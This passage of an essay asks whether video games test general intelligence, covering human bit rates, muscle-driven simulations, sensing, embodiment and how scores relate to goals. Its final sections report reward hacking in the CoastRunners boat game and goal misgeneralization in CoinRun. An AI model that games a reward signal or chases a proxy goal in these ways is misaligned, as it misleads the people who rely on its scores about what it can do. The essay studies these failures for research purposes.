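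Two of the estimates concern video games. Zheng and Meister report about 7 bits per second for Tetris, in which the player rotates and positions falling pieces. They allow up to 36 placements for each piece and put the best players at three or four pieces a second. The arithmetic looks wrong, because 7 is the result of multiplying 36 by the speed and then taking the logarithm. Each placement is worth at most log<sub>2</sub> 36, or 5.2 bits, and multiplying that by the speed gives an upper limit of 16 to 21 bits per second. The actual rate should be lower, since good players rarely consider all 36 placements equally promising.

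One estimate puts StarCraft professionals at 16.7 bits per second during intense fighting, when they reach 1,000 actions a minute. It assumes one bit per action because players use a few keys over and over and often repeat an order. That may be too low for mouse clicks, which also specify a location on the map. But in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people clicking on targets conveyed only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with the mouse, so counting the clicks separately would not change the order of magnitude. At 16.7 bits per second, a professional would need about five seconds to express the 86 bits that a single StarCraft choice could in theory carry.

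If people act at roughly 10 bits per second, the Atari joystick has several times the capacity they need, so the size of the action space is not the main constraint on a human player. AlphaStar's results suggest something similar for machines. Vinyals and colleagues limited the rate at which it could act, to keep the contest fair. Lowering the limit made it weaker, but so did raising it, possibly because with a higher limit the program spent more effort on refining small manoeuvres than on learning varied strategies.

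### What the estimate leaves out

One objection to Zheng and Meister's estimate bears directly on the comparison with games. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

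Paradromics estimated the information rate of human posture at about 465 bits per second by giving each of 14 groups of joints ten possible positions and sampling them ten times a second. The company sells a high-capacity connection to the brain, so it has an interest in the question. The estimate is also too high as a measure of what people express, because Paradromics treated every joint as independent, contrary to the evidence on synergies, and counted every difference in posture as meaningful. For example, a person who sways slightly while waiting for a bus conveys nothing by it. But the sway includes the small corrections that keep the person from falling, and Zheng and Meister's method doesn't count them unless staying upright is the task.

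The same method is hard to apply to activities without a correct answer. Zheng and Meister admit that throughput would be hard to define for dancing, let alone measure. Their evidence therefore comes largely from games, sports and other tasks with a clear standard of success, which critics say differ most from ordinary life. Evidence about other animals is also scarce. Zheng and Meister could find no measurement for a whole fly. They reanalysed data on tethered flies turning in response to a rotating scene and got 0.62 bits per second, but this covers only one of the many ways a fly can move.

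Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers an explanation that fits both sides. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn next. To make each turn, the fingers must grip, the muscles must coordinate and the sense of touch must correct small errors. Practised routines in the brain and spinal cord handle most of this. The estimate of 10 bits per second covers only the decisions, not the faster and more complicated movements that carry them out.

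On this account, a game's controls resemble decisions more than movements. When a player presses a button to make a character jump, the software moves the legs, which in a real jumper would take the spinal cord and a lifetime of practice. The player still decides when to jump. The controls therefore simplify movement, but they remove much less of the decision-making than a comparison of 18 actions with 600 muscles suggests. How much this simplification matters depends on whether moving a complicated body takes general intelligence.

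### Narrow systems that control many muscles

In 2022 Siqi Liu and colleagues at DeepMind taught simulated humanoids with 56 degrees of freedom to play two-a-side football. The players first learned to imitate recordings of human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played matches against one another. They learned to run, tackle and pass, but only in simulated football.

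Simulated muscles are harder to control than simulated joints, because there are more of them and each can only pull. MyoSuite, a free collection of muscle-driven body models, hosts a regular competition called the MyoChallenge. The latest round at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was in 2025, as the NeurIPS (2026) competition list has no successor. One of its tasks was to return table tennis balls with a simulated arm and trunk, using 275 controls. The other was to walk up to a football and score a penalty with simulated legs and a trunk, using 290 muscles. Earlier rounds used at most 80 controls. The organisers simplified both tasks by leaving the arms off the footballer and letting the table tennis player's pelvis slide into position.

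Wang and colleagues first ran two standard reinforcement learning methods on each task for ten million steps. In table tennis, the best version gave each group of muscles one command and made the training gradually harder, and it succeeded 2% of the time. Every other version scored zero. In football, no method learned to stand up.

This gives some support to critics of small action spaces. PPO, one of the methods that failed, was also used to train OpenAI Five, so an approach that mastered a demanding game could not keep a simulated body upright. But the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play gave it roughly a million times as many decisions to learn from as PPO had with the simulated body.

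The competitors did much better. In the opening phase, with fixed conditions, the winning teams scored 100% in both tasks. The organisers then varied conditions such as the path and speed of the ball, and the winners' success rates fell to 64% in table tennis and 32% in football. Only one team had any success at football.

ActingAI won at table tennis by having its learning system control the muscles indirectly. The team used the physics of the ball to build a planner that predicted the ball's flight and worked out where the bat should be. A network trained with PPO then chose the joint angles to put it there, and a separate controller turned those angles into muscle signals. The network could ignore the muscles because the team had proved that the joint angles and their rates of change determine what the muscles must do. Engineers had supplied much of the solution, which is one of the ways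 Chollet says developers can buy skill.

Controlling a large action space does not require general intelligence, since the winning systems do it and each of them can do only one thing. Wang and colleagues note that humanoid robots, whose bodies are simpler to control than muscled ones, have learned acrobatics and martial arts. Systems that control robots can also rely on pattern matching. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot policy on scenes where the layout of objects indicated the task. When they changed the instruction but kept the layout, the policy completed the requested task in none of the trials. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, it succeeded 97% of the time.

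A small action space makes games easier for a learning system, but having the system control 290 muscles instead of a joystick would not turn a test of narrow skill into a test of general intelligence.

### Is moving a body part of intelligence?

Critics can reply that their view explains why the competition systems fail. They hold that coordinating a body in an unpredictable world is a large part of intelligence. The systems have learned to coordinate a body but not to cope with an unpredictable world, and games test neither ability.

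Biology gives this reply some support. Zheng and Meister note that only organisms that move have nervous systems, and that some researchers have long argued that the brain's main purpose is to control movement. They suggest that human thought reuses machinery that first steered simple animals towards food, which would explain why people pursue only one train of thought at a time. A hint of this is that memory champions memorise digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the digits along the route. Jiang notes that mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their brain rhythms have much the same frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscle works at a similar speed in all mammals, and the brain has to keep pace with it.

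These are arguments about where intelligence came from, and an ability can stop depending on what gave rise to it. People who lose control of their bodies do not lose their intelligence. Zheng and Meister describe a brain implant that lets a paralysed person write by imagining handwriting, at 90 characters a minute or about 1.5 bits per second. A joystick can transmit information much faster, yet the writer can compose anything that another person could. People born with very little control of their muscles can also grow up with ordinary intelligence, so skilled control of a body cannot be essential to intelligence, even for developing it.

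A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, yet it performs aerobatics, finds its way by smell, courts and fights. It controls its body in a turbulent and unpredictable world better than most robots do. Such control is probably not most of what people mean by general intelligence, because a fly would then have most of it.

Whether a test should include bodily control therefore depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave it out. Legg and Hutter's measure includes environments in which the agent acts through a complicated body, and a test using only joystick games would leave out many of them. Chollet's definition would favor measuring how quickly a system learns to use an unfamiliar body, but MyoChallenge entrants had four months to prepare for theirs.

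The reply's strongest claim is about unpredictability. The MyoChallenge winners controlled hundreds of muscles and succeeded every time when conditions stayed the same, but their success rate fell by between a third and two-thirds when conditions varied. The changes caused them more difficulty than the number of muscles did, and a game designer can introduce changes without adding buttons.

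## How does sensing in a game compare with sensing in the world?

Critics of games also argue that a player's sensory input is simple and clean. Its simplicity can be judged by counting what reaches the player. The stronger objection is that the input is clean, meaning that the player doesn't have to work out which parts of it matter.

### Counting what reaches the player

The Atari 2600's screen, according to Bellemare and colleagues, is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours. Choosing one colour out of 128 takes 7 bits, so a full screen takes 160 × 210 × 7 = 235,200 bits. The console that draws this picture has 128 bytes of working memory, a figure so small that the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) includes a note that it is not a typo. In bits, the quantities are:

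| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the console | 1,024 |
| Game code on a cartridge | 16,000–33,000 |
| One full screen | 235,200 |
| One second of play at 60 screens a second | 14 million |
| One second of input to the human senses | about 1 billion |

The last row is an estimate by Zheng and Meister, and the others follow from the hardware.

The working memory has to hold nearly everything that changes during play. Breakout's wall takes 108 bits, one for each brick, and the ball and paddle take a few dozen more. The picture takes up about 230 times as many bits as the situation it depicts, so most of the picture is repetition.

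In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), researchers estimated the background from 18,000 samples of random play and subtracted it from the screen. They then divided the screen into a grid of 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which colours appeared in each tile. The subtraction works because an Atari background mostly stays still. An animal looking for a predator in a wood has no record of the wood without the predator to compare with what it sees.

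The original Atari games are also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same screens. John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, pointed out in his notes for an AI research talk, *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), that a program can therefore learn to play without looking at the screen, just by keeping track of its own past actions. Even the slightest noise makes that method useless, which is why newer versions repeat some actions at random.

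Human eyes take in far more. In 1990 Christine Curcio and colleagues counted the light-sensitive cells in eight human retinas and found an average of 92 million rods, which work in dim light, and 4.6 million cones, which work in daylight and distinguish colours. Only about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, so the retina condenses its signals roughly a hundredfold. If people express about 10 bits per second through their behaviour, their eyes take in roughly a hundred million bits for every bit they express.

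A person playing Breakout has more than a hundred cones for every pixel on the screen, so the game uses little of what their eyes can take in. This is a limit of old consoles. A modern high-definition game at 60 frames a second sends about 3 billion raw bits per second to the monitor. That figure overstates the information, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike, but the picture is certainly not small. Critics of recent games therefore have to argue that the input is too clean, rather than too small.

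### Someone has already chosen what matters

Game artists decide what a player needs to notice and make it easy to notice. The camera follows the hero, a key glows, enemies stand out from the scenery, and a bar in the corner shows how much health is left. Much of the brain's work in sensing is discarding most of the billion bits it receives each second, and a game's designers have done a good part of that work in advance.

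Games don't always give the player a complete picture, however. The old Atari hardware could draw only a few moving objects at once, so many games flicker, and an object may be missing from a given frame. Even an Atari player therefore sometimes has to remember something that is not in view. Carmack counts the flicker as a drawback of Atari for research.

An animal's senses are noisier and more varied than a game's inputs. The number of photons reaching the eye varies unpredictably, which matters most in the dark, and the same object looks different in shade, in sun and half hidden behind a bush. In 1979 the physiologists Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated that about 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch from the palm side of one hand. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register where the limbs are and how hard they are pulling, and organs in the inner ear register tilt and acceleration.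 Internal senses monitor hunger, thirst, temperature and the need for air. The closest equivalent to these internal senses in most games is the health bar, which reduces the body's condition to one number and is always accurate.

Perceiving also takes movement. Sharp vision covers only a patch about the width of a thumb held at arm's length, so the eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second. To feel whether cloth is rough, people slide their fingers over it, and to judge a box's weight, they lift it. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much this matters by raising pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a patterned drum. One kitten walked around the drum while bars and pulleys moved the other in a basket to match, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to avoid an apparent drop, but the passengers, whose own movements had not controlled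 what they saw, did not. The passengers recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light.

In Breakout the whole court is in view from the start, so players don't have to look for anything. In a three-dimensional game, players have to turn the camera to see what is behind them. A critic who has Atari in mind will therefore overstate the difference between sensing in a game and sensing in the world.

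### The big world hypothesis

The reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton made a more general version of the complaint in 2024. Their big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, is that agents often have to make decisions in a world vastly larger than themselves. They expect this to remain true as computers improve, and one reason to agree is that the world contains all the other computers, which will be improving too.

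If the hypothesis is right, the agent can never store the best response to everything. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that it must instead choose well what information to take in, keep and discard. It also has reason to keep learning, because an approximate solution that works in one place will need adjusting in the next. They add that the artificial environments researchers have built to study this kind of learning don't fit the hypothesis very well.

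An agent can be larger than an ordinary game, though it is smaller than the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that the usual training environment has a limited size, while developers can always make the agent bigger. For example, a neural network with a million four-byte weights takes up four megabytes, nearly a thousand times as much as an Atari game's code and working memory together. Such an agent has room to store the whole game, including its rules, and has no reason to keep learning once it plays perfectly. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope in a world too large for it to store.

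This argument works for Breakout but not for every game, because small rules can generate a very large world. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet no computer could store the best move for every position. Lewandowski and colleagues give a more extreme example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells with no player. Each cell changes colour according to its eight neighbours, and on an infinite grid this rule can carry out any computation, including one that simulates an agent. They prove that an agent inside such a world, however large, is always limited compared with the world. Opponents can also make a game big. StarCraft's rules never change, but people who play it against each other face minds as complex as their own.

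Not everyone accepts that the real world will stay out of reach. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), according to which different AI models, as they grow, come to represent reality in the same way. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, an agent trained in sufficiently rich simulations should be able to act in the real world without further learning, and the gap between games and the real world would shrink as games improved.

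### Games that wait for the player

The world also changes while an animal is still making sense of it. According to Carmack, a person takes more than 160 milliseconds to react to a signal, and a tennis serve at 50 metres a second travels about 8 metres in that time. A player who swung at the place where they last saw the ball would miss, so the brain has to predict where the ball will be.

Most game-playing software does not have to respond in real time. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical Atari* that reinforcement learning benchmarks work like turn-based games, in which the environment waits for the agent to respond. In an ordinary Atari benchmark, the software computes the next step only after the agent has responded, whether that takes a millisecond or a week. A person playing Breakout has to react while the ball is moving.

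Carmack's 2025 talk was largely about ending this arrangement. His team at Keen Technologies, the company he founded to develop artificial general intelligence, built a robot to play a real Atari console. A camera watched the screen, a laptop ran the learning program, and motors pushed the joystick. *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), Amii's page for the recording, summarises his view that AI research is too comfortable in turn-based simulations.

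Two problems appeared immediately. Some of the newer, more efficient learning systems took far too long to choose an action, so they could act only rarely. There was also a delay between a screen's appearance and the effect of the response. Older, simpler algorithms coped with the delay fairly well, though their scores fell quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the best modern ones did very badly because their predictions assume that an action takes effect immediately. Their high scores had partly reflected how well they suited a game that waits for each action.

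Carmack wrote that the trickiest part of the project was reading the score. On a computer this takes no perception. According to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the software extracts the score from the console's memory using instructions written separately for each game. With a camera, the system has to recognize the digits in the image. The team gave up on some games because the score disappeared or moved around during play.

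The 2026 paper describes a sturdier version, which costs under $1,000 to build. Its delay is about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, not counting the time a neural network takes to choose an action. Javed and colleagues had it learn six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours each and repeated every run at least four times. It improved at all six games without human help, over about 145 hours in total.

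The researchers then moved the trained programs to a second robot with the same design. Performance fell in all six games, and most in those that depend on timing. In Pong, the program moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing. The program improved in two of the games when the researchers let it continue learning on the new robot. This supports the idea that an agent in the physical world should never stop learning, because even two robots built from the same parts differed enough to reduce performance. It is weaker evidence about the platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns very large models, because this was a small network trained on only one robot.

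Javed and colleagues' robot plays through a camera, but they arranged much of the scene to suit it. They replaced the original console with a small device that displays markers, similar to QR codes, at the corners of the picture so that the program can find the screen. More markers at the side signal each reward, so the program doesn't have to read the score. The camera's focus and exposure are fixed. The robot has to deal with delay and mechanical variation, but it doesn't have to work out which part of the room is the game.

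### What general models perceived when they played

Carmack also said he had not moved on to Pokémon or Minecraft because complicated games strongly tempt developers to read the game's internal data instead of its picture, which he called cheating. Developers of general models that have since played complicated games have found this temptation hard to resist.

In September 2026 an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a puzzle game in which the player crosses rooms by opening pairs of linked doorways. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished after 3,336 tool calls, each a request from the model to the software around it, at a nominal cost of $571. Astra received screenshots and data on the character's position. The game was frozen while the model thought and ran only while it carried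 out the planned moves. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that Astra had no walkthrough.

The full recording lasts about 24 hours, or about two hours with the pauses cut, so each call took about 26 seconds on average and moved the game forward by about two seconds. The run is good evidence that a general model can understand a three-dimensional space from still pictures well enough to solve spatial puzzles in it, which would have seemed far off a few years earlier. It doesn't test perception at the speed of play, because freezing the game also stops its timers, including the countdown in Portal's final fight.

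The position data are harder to judge. They were an advantage over a person at a keyboard, who has to work out where the character is from the picture. But a person walking through a real room senses their own movement through their muscles and inner ear, and the coordinates partly substitute for that. The coordinates are also exact and never drift, unlike any animal's sense of where it is. CozyBlaze said the run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

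A few weeks later Astra completed the opening area for orc characters in World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, without seeing any images of it. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that this took 40 minutes, with no deaths. The details come from 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, a Chinese-language report. Astra played on a private server through an open-source program that left it to build its own tools, including code to read 28 types of message that the server sends to players' computers. Where a person sees a boar running towards them, Astra received the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health. It took the requirements of each quest from the server's database, which the developer compared to a person spending hours reading a fan site. It also wrote a route-finder that used the server's own map of walkable ground.

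An ordinary player's computer receives the same messages and turns them into pictures. But the messages remove the hardest part of seeing, which is dividing a scene into objects and working out what each one is. The method failed in a few places where the map marked ground as walkable although there should have been a wall, and Astra walked straight through. The game allowed this without penalty, but a person looking at the screen would have known that something was wrong. Still, the session shows that a model can build its own way of sensing out of unfamiliar data, which seems closer to general intelligence than recognising a boar.

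In October 2026, four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft, starting with bare hands in a randomly generated world and ending with the defeat of the Ender Dragon. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that this took 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which the agents died 605 times. The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a library for writing Minecraft bots, which supplies the surroundings as data. They wrote 2,783 programs, or about one every two and a half minutes for each agent. A program can react at once while the model is still thinking about the next one, so the agents could play without pausing the game. This did not work very smoothly, as the team died about every three minutes on average. Reaching the dragon's realm took 13 and a half hours, and destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon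 took 13 more.

Some newer tests deliberately restore time pressure. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks in which the world keeps changing and agents can fail by responding too slowly. An agent could fail such a task because of slow thinking, poor perception or poor judgement, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

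Whether slowness should count against a model depends on what the test is for. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities, and an agent meant to drive a car has to be quick. For an agent meant to do mathematics, slowness would be an irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think that better cameras and stricter clocks would not be enough, because intelligence begins with a body acting in the physical world. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the living one at dealing with the physical world, rather than hold a conversation. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They wanted to shift attention from games and language, which are particularly human achievements, to the abilities that people share with other animals.

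The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason for this in 1988. It was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec argued that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult only because people are not yet good at it. On this view, games test only the easy part of intelligence. An essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, similarly argues that a complete definition of general intelligence must cover problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot.

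People who have lost senses are evidence on the other side. Helen Keller became deaf and blind at 19 months, and later earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books. At 19, after an infection, Ian Waterman lost touch and the sense of body position below the neck. He taught himself to walk again by watching his legs, and his reasoning was unaffected. These cases, and those of the people described earlier who have little control of their muscles, make it very hard to argue that any particular sense or skill is necessary for thought.

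The cases of Keller and Waterman don't quite show that a body is unnecessary. Keller had touch, smell and movement, and first understood what a word was when water ran over one hand while her teacher spelled into the other. Waterman had 19 years of ordinary sensation to draw on. No one has grown up without any senses, so human evidence cannot settle whether a body is necessary.

AI systems can do without a body, at least for reasoning. Language models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Defenders of embodiment can answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so gained bodily experience second-hand. That may well be true, but if second-hand experience is enough, a system doesn't need a body of its own to reason.

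Moravec's observation still holds, and the theorems fit it, since he expected machines to master abstract work first. They undermine the stronger claim that abstract reasoning has to be built on perception and movement. It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that a system that proves theorems but cannot untie a knot is not general across everything people do. Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, would not require the ability to untie a knot, but The Gradient's would.

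Carmack suggested a test that combines the two sides of the argument. He wrote that anyone who thinks embodied general intelligence is close should ask their dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. The robot would have to find the screen, work the joystick and cope with its own delays before it could start learning the game. An emulator would instead provide the game as a clean picture and 18 numbered actions.

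## What difference do stated goals and clear win conditions make?

The critics' remaining premises are that a game states the player's goal in advance and has a clear rule for winning. Critics often add the running score without distinguishing it from the goal or the win condition. This section starts with the score because programs that learn by practice rely on it most.

### What a score does for a learner

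In Breakout, hitting a brick earns one point in the bottom rows and seven in the top rows, and the points appear immediately. The score therefore lets a learner find out which events count, when they happen and how much they are worth. Reinforcement learning uses all of this information, strengthening the choices before a larger reward more than those before a smaller one.

Learning is easier when points come soon after the action that earned them. In Breakout, the paddle movement that sends the ball towards a brick comes only a second or so before the points, so few other choices could have earned them. Chess gives no points along the way, so a beginner who loses after 40 moves can't tell from the result which move was the mistake.

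Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could simply carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules that forbid this because there would be no golf without them. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude. Someone who doesn't know the rules can usually still recognise the goal, such as a ball in a hole or a runner past a line, which is partly why it is so easy to check.

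C. Thi Nguyen built on Suits in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Nguyen argues that designers give players a temporary goal along with the obstacles, and that games appeal to people partly because the values in them are unusually clear. In ordinary life, someone may have to weigh a promotion against evenings with their children, with no common unit for comparing them and no final score. In a game, players know exactly what they are trying to achieve and, afterwards, how well they did. Nguyen also warns against expecting the same clarity elsewhere, as when someone who started walking for their health ends up walking to raise the number on a step counter.

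Critics can therefore object more precisely that games leave out the work of deciding what is worth doing. But Nguyen's account also gives some support to the other side. A person who plays chess in the afternoon and a cooperative game in the evening takes up one goal, drops it, and takes up another that may be its opposite. Switching goals easily requires flexibility, which a program would exercise on a varied set of games but not when trained on only one.

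### Goals, rewards and end states

A goal is what someone tells the player to achieve, a reward is a signal that arrives during play, and an end state is a definite point at which the player has won or finished. Games combine these in different ways:

| Game | Goal told to the player | Reward during play | Definite end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, in the rules | No | Yes |
| Breakout | No, though the score suggests it | Yes, for every brick | Yes, when the bricks or the lives run out |
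| *Red Dead Redemption* | Yes, for each mission | Yes, such as money | For each mission, but not for the game as a whole |
| Minecraft, as sold | No | No overall score | Killing the dragon brings up the credits, but play can continue |

Togelius and colleagues think AI beats people at board games and some video games because the constraints are clear and the goals fairly simple. *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a Popular Science article about their work, gives the example of the western *Red Dead Redemption*. Its missions have obvious resolutions, such as shooting the villain or stealing the horse, but it is much less obvious what it means to win a game about being a morally troubled outlaw.

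A reward during play helps a program that learns by trial and error. A stated goal helps a language model, which can read it and may never have practised the game. A definite end state mainly helps the tester, who has to score the attempt.

Four copies of Gemini 4 Argon played Minecraft with a stated goal but no score. According to Faldor and colleagues, their instructions about the game were a single paragraph, which gave the defeat of the Ender Dragon as the objective and "the only criterion". Twenty-seven hours after the start, a line in the server's log confirmed that they had won. A critic can fairly say that the agents were given a goal and a clear win condition, but not that a score taught them.

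Not all games state their goals in advance. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to infer the goal, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a domain kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. This distinction helps describe how learning in Breakout differs from learning in life. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) cites Hogarth's example of a kind domain, weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows a lot about how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and soon finds out whether it rained.

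Hogarth's example of a wicked learning environment is a story from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas about a New York doctor in the early twentieth century. The doctor was famous for feeling patients' tongues and predicting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The patients repeatedly fell ill as predicted because the doctor was spreading the disease by hand from one tongue to the next. Every case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill, and more experience would only have made matters worse.

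In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer redefined kind and wicked environments by comparing the setting where people acquire information with the one where they apply it, rather than by feedback. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't. Someone who studies successful restaurants to learn how to open one is in a wicked environment, because the restaurants that failed for doing the same things are no longer there to study.

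On either definition, Breakout is a kind learning environment for someone who wants to get better at Breakout. On the 2015 definition, it can still be a wicked one for a player who applies its lessons elsewhere, even if the score was quick and accurate. Critics who worry about clear scores are therefore partly worrying about how much the next setting will differ from the game.

### Needs and goals in living things

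A great tit in winter must eat enough during a short day to survive the night, but the fat it puts on slows its takeoff when a sparrowhawk attacks. In the 1990s Andrew Gosler and colleagues reported that great tits in England were heavier in the years when sparrowhawks were absent. The birds were balancing the risk of starving against the risk of being caught, without a scoring rule that set how many grams of fat a given risk of death was worth.

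Researchers can still describe such trade-offs mathematically. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an animal's reward is the amount by which an event brings its body closer to its ideal condition. The body's tendency to stay near that condition is called homeostasis. In one simple form:

D = √(h² + t²)  r = D<sub>before</sub> − D<sub>after</sub>

Here h and t are the animal's distances from its ideal food and water levels, D is its overall distance from the ideal, and r is the reward. If h is 3 and t is 4, D is 5. A drink that removes the thirst reduces D to 3, so r is 2. If the animal were not hungry, the same drink would reduce D from 4 to 0, and r would be 4. By contrast, a seven-point brick in Breakout is always worth seven points.

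Consequences in life can also come late and be impossible to undo. A squirrel that buries too few nuts in October may starve in February. A learner has to survive its mistakes to learn from them, and the Gemini agents could learn from 605 deaths because their characters came back after each one.

A further complication is that people invent goals that serve no obvious need. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable, because a goal contains structured information that helps a person think and plan. Someone who decides to cross a room without touching the floor has to notice which furniture would hold their weight, and may discover things about the room they would never have looked for. Chu's doctoral thesis, *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, claims that although many animals play, human play stands out for the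 diversity of its goals.

*Subjective functions* (2025) describes experiments in which children at play chose unusual goals. When an adult suggested making a game of fetching a pencil, children preferred to get it by jumping, which took more effort than necessary. In another task, most children who had been told to play followed a spiral on the ground. The children pursued these goals efficiently, jumping to get the pencil and keeping to the spiral.

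These are what Suits called unnecessary obstacles, except that the children created them themselves. A game usually tests only the pursuit of a goal after somebody has set it.

### High scores for the wrong goal

A clear score ought at least to settle what a program has learned to do. Two well-known experiments show that it doesn't.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a reinforcement learning agent on it. The company had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored on average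 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward before it reaches the goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to prevent this by basing the extra reward on changes in a quantity that depends only on the agent's situation, such as its distance along the course. A boat that circles through reappearing targets earns reward on every lap, but with this method it would lose on the way back what it gained on the way out, apart from a small correction if later rewards count for less.

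The agent found an excellent solution to the problem its trainers posed, and a person paid by the point might do the same. So the episode is poor evidence that the agent lacked ability. The failure was in interpreting the score, because anyone reading the benchmark would have seen 120% of human performance and concluded that the agent could race.

In CoastRunners the reward and the intended goal differed from the start. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which they agreed. CoinRun is a platform game where the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably across a large variety of computer-generated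 levels.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. They had learned to go right, which earned the same reward during training as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

In a maze from the same research, agents earned a reward for reaching a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the colour and not the shape. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

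Success rates can hide this kind of error. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and compared it with a simple program that moved right and jumped at random. On levels where the coin had been moved, the simple program got it 55.5% of the time, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The trained agent did 3.63 percentage points better, which may only reflect its skill at avoiding lava and monsters. A tester who saw a 59% success rate might well have concluded that the agent had learned to pursue the coin but was a little clumsy.

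More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

Nothing in the original agents' training distinguished the coin from the end of the level, so it would be harsh to call them stupid. A person would probably have guessed that the coin was the goal, but only because people know that coins are valuable. The training was kind by Hogarth's first definition, because feedback was immediate and accurate, but wicked by the 2015 one, because the agents applied their learning to different levels. Testers can find out which of several goals a player has learned from its score on altered levels, but not from its score on familiar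 ones.

### A setback in Minecraft

When a game has a clear but distant goal and no score along the way, a player has to sustain its own effort. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, tested this in September 2026 by having GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours, streamed on Twitch. Astra worked towards the game's usual ending, defeating the Ender Dragon. Vals AI designed the test independently of OpenAI.

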